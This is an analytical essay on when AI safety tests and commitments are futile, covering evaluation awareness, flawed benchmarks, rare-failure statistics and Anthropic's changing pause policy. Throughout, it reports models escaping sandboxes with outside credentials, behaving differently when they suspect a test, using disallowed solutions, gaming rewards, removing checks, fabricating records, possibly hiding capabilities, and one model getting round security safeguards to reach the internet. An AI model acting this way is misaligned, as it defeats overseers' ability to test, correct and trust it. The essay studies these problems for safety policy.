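Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often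 than any other recent Claude model, so the improvement may come partly from better behaviour and partly from better detection of tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure this with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. Reviewers used them on transcripts of the model's behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, awareness of the test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The model could have behaved better in all of these cases than it would in use, or worse, or some of each. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, a reader can't correct the audit's results or tell whether they still bear on the decision to release the model.

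### Questions with wrong answers

Faulty questions can also make a test useless, even if the model takes it honestly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that human engineers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems (16 per cent of the whole set), had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

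These faults affect scores in opposite directions, because a correct solution may fail and a model may pass by remembering the published one. The Opus 4.6 system card lists scores of 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6, 80.9 for its predecessor and 80.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If about 16 per cent of the problems are unfair, a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent without help from memory or luck. That leaves little room above the current scores to show that a model is better at programming.

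Anthropic used 45 of the harder problems from this benchmark as a safety checkpoint, which a model would cross by solving more than half. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of 22.5. If the flaws were as common among these 45 as among the problems OpenAI audited, only about 18 would be sound, and even a perfect programmer could fail to cross the checkpoint. Anthropic says it chose valid problems, so the number of sound ones is probably higher. Anthropic had also already put in place what the checkpoint requires, so little depended on the score.

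A model can also inflate its own score. With Claude's help, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 consistently used explicitly disallowed solutions in two parts of a code-optimisation test. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could tamper with its own evaluation while debugging the software, though it does not think that happened here.

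OpenAI later audited a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in July 2026. A new test needs the same inspection as the one it replaces, preferably before anyone relies on it.

### Failures too rare to count

If even the best possible result of a test would not provide the assurance a company needs, the test is futile for that purpose before anyone runs it. This can happen when a danger matters even though it is very rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and the company needs assurance that they will fail no more than about once a day. By the rule of three, testers need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If they run only 10,000 and see no failures, the rate could still be three in 10,000, or 300 failures a day.

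Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained this limit for software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered equipment such as flight controls, for which the aviation industry wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. They also showed that if a system has run for a period without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is only about one half. Engineers who claim more than this need other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with a very similar system.

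AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can afford three million trials if each is a short prompt, but not if each is an agent task lasting several hours. The trials must also resemble actual use, and a model that misbehaves only in response to an unusual signal could pass any number of trials that don't contain that signal.

METR, an independent organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, has a similar shortage of long, difficult tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a test had only five tasks of that length and a model solved three, the model's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere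 from about 15 to 95 per cent. Adding tasks is slow, because a person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

### What a weak test can still do

People usually defend a compromised test by saying that a failure may be informative even when a pass isn't, and this is often true. In the worked example, dangerous models pass the weakened test 90 per cent of the time. If the company starts with a 4 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, release is already permitted, so a pass wouldn't change the decision. But a failure would raise the chance to 7.7 per cent and block the release. A reviewer who considered only the pass would have rejected a test that could stop a dangerous model from being released.

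OpenAI audits its models by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. These problems need fixing however often they occur. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the audits do not show how often the problems occur in real use, and that their results depend on the auditors' access and resources. So a clean audit is much less informative than a failed one, unless people know how hard the auditors looked.

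A saturated test can also help a developer decide whether to release a new version, even if it is useless for choosing between two models that both score 99 per cent. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of tasks partly to detect regressions, cases where a new version does worse than the old one. If a model used to refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the next version refuses 90 per cent, the developer should find out why before releasing it.

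An unexpected drop in scores on a test of dangerous abilities can also be worth investigating. The virus protocols that experts wrote with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, down from 0.61 with Opus 4.5, although the newer model did better on other biology questions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz finds this suspicious and suggests comparing results on dangerous tasks with results on related harmless ones, to catch a model that hides what it can do. The drop may have a more ordinary cause, since the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, but testers can still check by making the comparison.

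Developers can often repair a test by replacing faulty questions, writing harder ones, running more trials or making the setting more realistic. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Anthropic recommends testing long conversations as well as single questions, checking AI graders against human experts, and measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones, all of which seem feasible.

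Repairs to an evaluation may not last. OpenAI says that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even in a simulation based on real conversations, inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can reveal that it is a test. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer can finish the repair before the decision is due, and how many models it is likely to work for. Apollo may well have been able to build a better test of Opus 4.6, but not in time for the launch, so the existing test was futile in practice for that decision.

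### Systems that nobody can safely test

Some researchers think that for certain systems no repair will be enough. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* paper, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues discuss long-term planning agents, systems that choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind could have reason to get rid of human control, because people might otherwise interfere with its goal.

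A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to take control is dangerous. Testers can remove the opportunity, but an agent that notices has every reason to behave well until it gets one, so they can't learn from its good behavior how it would act with a real opportunity.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Regulators would estimate the resources needed to build one, including computing power, and control access to them. Developers would have to report on relevant systems well before those systems became that capable. The decision would then depend on how developers built the system and what resources they used, which an inspector can check without giving the agent a chance to deceive anyone.

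If Cohen and colleagues are right, behavioural tests meant to clear these agents for release are strictly futile. Their argument depends on an agent that can tell a real opportunity from a staged one and would hide a goal in order to pursue it. Present models meet the first condition only some of the time, and the evidence on the second is mixed. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models behaved worse in the test than in use, which is unexpected if a model is hiding bad intentions. But Cohen and colleagues are writing about more capable systems, and a model that conceals its aims well would leave little trace in a study like that.

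Testers may also be able to resolve the dilemma by changing the model instead of the test. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that correspond to awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. If this method worked fully, an agent could treat a harmless imitation as real. It doesn't yet work fully because, according to Mowshowitz, the suppression mainly stopped the model from mentioning its awareness and had much less effect on awareness it did not mention.

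A prohibition also depends on measurement, because someone has to decide how much computing power makes an agent too capable. That threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power. Regulators would probably need to test the capabilities of weaker systems to keep it current. Those tests can still inform a decision, because they don't have to establish whether a very capable agent can be trusted.

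### When a test ends and nothing replaces it

Dropping a futile test loses no evidence relevant to the decision it served. In the worked example, the chance of danger stays at 10 per cent, and the company is still not allowed to release the model. Dropping the requirement along with the test would be a mistake. If a policy requires a company to show that its model is below some threshold, and the company can no longer show this, it should act as though the model has crossed the threshold until it can.

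Anthropic did part of this with Opus 4.6. Its policy required it to explain, if a model crossed the research threshold, how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote such an explanation for Opus 4.6 anyway, and METR (2026) reviewed it. The company had promised to do this for every more capable model so that compliance would not depend on difficult and subjective judgements. But it still had to decide officially whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and it relied on the staff survey to do so.

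In the headline result, none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, eleven had thought it unlikely, three had thought it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the latter five, some of whom had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent, and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It describes no similar conversations with the eleven. Some of them may have misread the question too, and correcting errors only among the five will push the total toward "unlikely".

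Mowshowitz wonders whether the follow-up amounted to reminding staff how important it was not to say yes. He also objects to the wording, which asked whether the replacement was more than 50 per cent likely. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the result would have been zero out of 16, even though they thought the model quite likely to qualify. Ruling something out requires a much lower probability than that. Anthropic had set no number of positive answers that would have changed its verdict, so the survey had the same defect as a test with no threshold.

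Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, said relying on the survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development temporarily. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the procedure "objectively nuts", but added that Anthropic and its competitors were under almost no pressure to do anything else. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under its existing safeguards but objected to how Anthropic reached it.

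Asking staff has some value because they see how the model copes with weeks of real work, which fixed tests rarely measure. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not the heaviest users. Staff reported that the model lost track of large bodies of code and struggled to revise its plans. But they work for the company whose product they are judging. A better survey would ask for probabilities, include outsiders with access to the model, and specify in advance which answer would count as a warning.

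In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's wider argument that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research was very low. METR's November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was more favourable to the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

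By then Anthropic was relying less on fixed tasks and more on the speed of its own progress. It combines many benchmark scores into one index and estimates how much faster the index is rising than before. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of its research, and the company stated that its internal use of the model did not do this. Mowshowitz replies that a company cannot rule out a factor of 2 when its own interval includes it. The index measures acceleration from any cause, so the part due to AI is smaller if anything else contributed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR similarly estimated 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration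 to AI.

These assessments still rely partly on staff opinion. In METR's informal polls and interviews, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole was not moving 12 times as fast, so a reviewer has to know whether the threshold refers to individual productivity or the company's overall pace. Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

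An imprecise measurement can still inform a decision if the decision rule covers unclear results. An interval from 1.62 to 2.28 cannot show whether progress has doubled, but it would trigger a rule that requires action unless the whole interval lies below 2. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing the day after it released Mythos 5.2 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

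## Judging measures that depend on what other developers do

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training and releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. It argued that rivals would carry on regardless, so stopping might make the world as a whole less safe even if it made Anthropic's own models safer.

The promise to hold back may have been conditionally futile if rivals would carry on, since it could work only if they held back too. Judging this requires evidence of how other companies behave, which tests of the measure itself cannot provide.

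### The argument step by step

The introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the core of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses to add safeguards, the others do not slow down.
3. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
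4. A developer that pauses alone therefore achieves nothing, or makes the world less safe.

Anthropic was more cautious, saying only that a pause by a single developer could make the world less safe and that the situation had not yet arisen.

Showing that a lone pause would achieve nothing does not show that it would do harm. To show harm, Anthropic needs step 3 and must also show that the influence it would lose is worth more than the pause. Someone who doubts that the influence is worth more can accept that a lone pause is futile and still see no safety reason against it. The only remaining objection would be the money Anthropic would lose.

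Steps 1 and 2 alone don't even establish that a measure is futile, because that also depends on how the developers' risks combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The island floods if the sea gets over the lowest section, so raising any other section is useless. Misuse of AI is often like this, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

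Accidents are different, because each developer adds its own risk. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. The pause is futile only if it makes the other four more dangerous, for example because they gain customers and use the revenue to train larger models. If the chance for each of the four rises to 2.5 per cent, the total is back at 9.6 per cent. To support its argument, Anthropic therefore needs evidence that a pause would make rivals more dangerous, not just that they would keep going.

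Steps 2 and 3 are also in tension, because step 3 assumes that a careful company can influence the industry, while step 2 assumes that its rivals will ignore its restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls such effects very strong, and stronger when Anthropic is in the lead. If he is right, some rivals might copy a pause too. The two steps are consistent if companies copy practices that are easy to adopt but not those that require large sacrifices, which is plausible, though Anthropic would have to show it.

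### What Anthropic promised before and what it promises now

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's promise to pause through successive versions of the policy. Under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

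The second version widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle.

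Version 3.0 removed the promise and split the policy into two parts. Anthropic will take some measures whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections meant to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Other measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic weakened no safeguard already in place, but it changed its default for future ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

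Anthropic's second reason for the change was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, and it is at least as strong a reason to change how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold as it is to drop the pause.

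Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
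| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary | One careless competitor is enough to cancel it |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | No promise to delay |

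None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic could still pause in that case and says it would strongly consider doing so. This gap may soon have practical consequences, because the definition of "highly capable" corresponds to the research threshold that Anthropic said in November it had met.

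### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause much like Anthropic's old footnote. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

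In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described certain safeguards as having much less value to society unless developers adopt them widely. It recommended these safeguards to the industry and said up front that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This approach is closer to Anthropic's current one, but it has no list of situations in which the company would delay.

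OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because relaxing a requirement involves a public announcement. The clause also limits how far a company can relax its safeguards, since they must remain stronger than the careless rival's. But if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own a great deal, as long as it judged the effect on overall risk to be small. Any one company's addition to the risk will look smaller when the industry is already more dangerous.

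Conditions of this kind can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose three companies would each adopt a safeguard if they had strong evidence that the other two would. If none can provide that evidence first, none will adopt the safeguard, even though all three are willing. An outside body could solve this by collecting a promise from each company and announcing all three together.

### Objections, and how Anthropic answers them

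The most obvious objection is that Anthropic made the promise for the very situation in which it now declines to keep it. A company with no competitors can pause without losing much and hardly needs to promise in advance. Williams and Freund report that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them, which has somewhat reduced trust in the company.

They nevertheless mildly favour the change. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. Their preference is reasonable if a pause means falling permanently behind, but less convincing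 for a pause of a few weeks, which Anthropic turned out to be able to manage nine months later.

Restraint can also work by changing what governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. The new policy replaces the pause with published risk reports, in which Anthropic could state that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and release its model anyway. They doubt such a report would provoke the same reaction. They also argue that a company that sees collective action as the problem should push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had answered that sufficient regulation did not look likely. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. That partly meets their objection,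 but it doesn't replace the signal a pause would send.

Anthropic makes more money if its argument is right, and the argument depends on Anthropic's own estimates of how rivals would respond and how much good its influence does. This conflict of interest doesn't refute the argument. Competitors can also use the same reasoning. If five developers each refuse to pause because the other four won't, each has predicted the others correctly, but all five continue because they accept the argument. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will cite the new version of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own.

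One check is whether the company would accept the measure if every competitor did too. If not, competition is not its real reason for refusing. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others do. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, evidence that rivals would cooperate would not change his mind, and critics should instead argue with him about whether AI can be made safe.

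### How likely others must be to follow

Suppose that a developer is considering a pause. If its rivals follow, the risk of catastrophe falls by 4 percentage points. If they don't, it rises by 0.5 points, because the developer loses influence to less careful companies. With q as the chance that the rivals follow, the expected change in risk is

−4q + 0.5(1 − q)

The pause therefore reduces risk on average when q is above 0.5/4.5, or about 11 per cent. So a developer can have good reason to try the pause even if it believes its rivals will probably ignore it. At q = 20 per cent, for example, the pause has an 80 per cent chance of failing but lowers risk by 0.4 points on average.

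The break-even chance depends heavily on the two estimates.

| Fall in risk if rivals follow | Rise in risk if they do not | Chance of being followed needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.5 points | 11% |
| 4 points | 2 points | 33% |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 33% |
| 1 point | 2 points | 67% |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so a company that would rather not pause can choose the last row, and a campaigner can choose the first. The rise in risk deserves the closest scrutiny, because without it any chance that other developers would follow would be enough to justify a pause. Anyone who claims that pausing would increase risk should be able to name what the developer would lose, such as a research programme that needs the newest models, and explain why nobody else would do that work.

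The calculation also assumes that the rivals would not have slowed down anyway. Suppose there was already a 25 per cent chance that they would, perhaps after an accident of their own, and that the developer would then have joined them and achieved the same 4-point fall in risk. Waiting would lower risk by 1 point on average. Pausing first does better only if it raises the chance that the rivals slow down above one third, where the average reduction from pausing is also 1 point (4 × 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3). If pausing raises the chance only to 30 per cent, the developer should wait, even though 30 per cent is well above the original break-even point of 11 per cent.

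A developer can limit the possible loss by pausing briefly and resuming if nobody follows. If that cuts the rise from 0.5 to 0.1 points and leaves the benefit unchanged, the break-even chance falls from 11 per cent to 2.4 per cent. But a short pause gives rivals less time to respond and regulators less reason to act, so the benefit would probably shrink too.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

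Philosophers have long debated whether people can defend taking part in something harmful by saying that it would happen without them. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. A developer who releases a dangerous model because a rival is about to release one has much the same defence.

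Glover also imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans, and 100 bandits. If each bandit steals one bowl, each clearly harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, although none of them would notice what any single bandit took. Glover answered that a bandit who takes an imperceptible share of a perceptible harm is responsible for that share, and that these shares add up to a whole meal across all the bowls. This reasoning suits risks that add up across developers, but it doesn't help with the scientist, whose refusal would leave just as many weapons in the world.

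In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, five developers who each release a dangerous model may all be acting wrongly, even if each is right that the other four would have released theirs anyway.

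Parfit's principle is about wrongdoing, so it doesn't settle whether a measure is futile, which depends on the measure's effects. A company might refuse on principle to build a dangerous model while admitting that its refusal protects nobody. If the refusal would increase the danger, as step 3 implies, the principle is harder to apply, because the people it is meant to protect would be worse off.

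In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan defended an answer based on effects alone. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, one batch after every 25th sale. A shopper who buys one chicken probably changes nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is one extra chicken ordered, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually.

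Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real supply chains contain slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers absorb small changes in demand, so the chance that one purchase triggers an order may be far below 1 in 25, and the expected effect may be close to zero. Kagan's method still works, but it requires estimating the probability from how the market works rather than dividing one by the batch size.

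Restraint in AI can have thresholds as well. Suppose a legislature would pass a law reducing risk by 4 points once three of the five leading developers had paused. If one developer has a 20 per cent chance of being the third, its pause is worth 0.8 points on average, before subtracting any harm. Budolfson's objection would apply if legislators would wait for a disaster no matter how many companies paused. But there are only a few leading developers, and their announcements are public. Each can therefore judge the others' readiness to pause much better than a shopper can judge the state of a butcher's stock, and its decision is much more likely to be the one that reaches the threshold.

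### What developers did in 2026

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined the call. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Within three months both companies had held something back.

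| When | What the developer did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its highly capable models | A model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models | To improve security and alignment |

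Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes OpenAI's September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted rollout among a series of incidents that year. OpenAI acted after an incident of its own, so there is little reason to think it was following Anthropic. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, but he did not present it as a response to OpenAI either. These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of step 2, in which competitors never slow down, but they don't show that one developer's restraint causes another's.

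The best evidence that developers follow each other's safety measures concerns a less demanding one. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise. By December both had let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that they had not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

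Anthropic's treatment of a more demanding measure fits the same pattern. Amodei suggested that after training a significantly more powerful model, a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic itself will try 14 days. A company would not bother with 14 days if it thought a lone delay was completely useless, and it might have chosen 60 if it expected others to follow. Amodei argues that the shorter period prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

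The year's events provide less evidence about step 3, the loss of influence. OpenAI said that its pause weakened its competitive position, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after his announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news. The delay also had benefits that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic moved staff to safety work and, by its own account, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

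Six weeks is also a short time. A developer three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks and all of it in an indefinite pause. Anthropic also kept releasing models between September and November, including updates to its most capable ones. Anthropic's delay therefore shows that a company can sustain a little restraint under competition, but its argument against longer pauses is still largely untested.

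### Finding out whether others have followed

If a developer's promise depends on what its competitors do, judging it requires evidence about them. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. He would base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when its logarithm falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7.

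Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total prediction error of 910 on the logarithmic scale. The first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 910/1,300 = 0.70, while the second divides it into 1,800 and scores 0.51, so it appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of words would correct this by giving both models 0.91, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he left open which advance in monitoring would allow developers to go further and who would verify it.

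Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company log how much computing it uses for each purpose and publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. They think that companies under pressure could cheat the basic scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size would be too small to hide a fall from 66 to 20 per cent, but it might hide a company's failure to make a much smaller cut.

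Anyone who calls a measure conditionally futile should write down which developers would have to follow, what they would have to do and what evidence would show it. "Useless unless others join" is too vague for anyone to tell when the condition has been met. People could check and work towards a more specific condition, such as "useless unless the four other leading developers cut capabilities research to 20 per cent of their computing, as shown by audited records". The verdict may also need revising soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date, and the company's delayed training run is due to begin the same month.

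## Weighing the costs of a measure that works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for prizes of up to $15,000, without finding a universal jailbreak. But that version also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

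No company could run a chatbot like that, whether or not the classifier worked. Someone who wants to drop a working measure has to show how large its drawbacks are, how much its protection is worth, and how far the drawbacks may exceed the benefit before the measure should be dropped. Trials can help with the first two, but people with the same figures can choose different limits for the third.

### What a measure can cost

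A safety measure can use up money and computing power, delay other work, block people with legitimate purposes, cause damage itself, or make people believe they are safer than they are.

Computing is the easiest cost to count because it appears on a bill, while staff time is easier to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), three months of work by all 150 costs $15 million, not counting the value of the features that weren't developed.

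Anthropic also accepted delays. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. A month's freeze may delay a launch by a month, or not at all if something else, such as a wait for more chips, was already holding it up. A delay may also reduce a developer's influence over its rivals, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

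The value of blocked uses is harder to estimate. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Selected companies had been using Mythos to find and fix software flaws, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Dozens of security leaders warned that the government's action might weaken American defences against hacking, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

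Here the harm and the benefit can both be counted in break-ins, so they can be compared directly. The controls reduce break-ins only if they stop more than they leave defenders unable to prevent. If they stop 20 a year but leave defenders unable to prevent 50 others, they add 30. Nobody seems to have estimated either number, and customers who have lost a tool have a reason to emphasize the break-ins they could have prevented with it. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, but that later models might be able to do serious harm.

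### How large a cost is too large

A measure that costs $50 million a year might lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. On average it would save 0.2 per cent of $10 billion, or $20 million a year. That is less than the measure costs, so it would fail a plain cost–benefit analysis.

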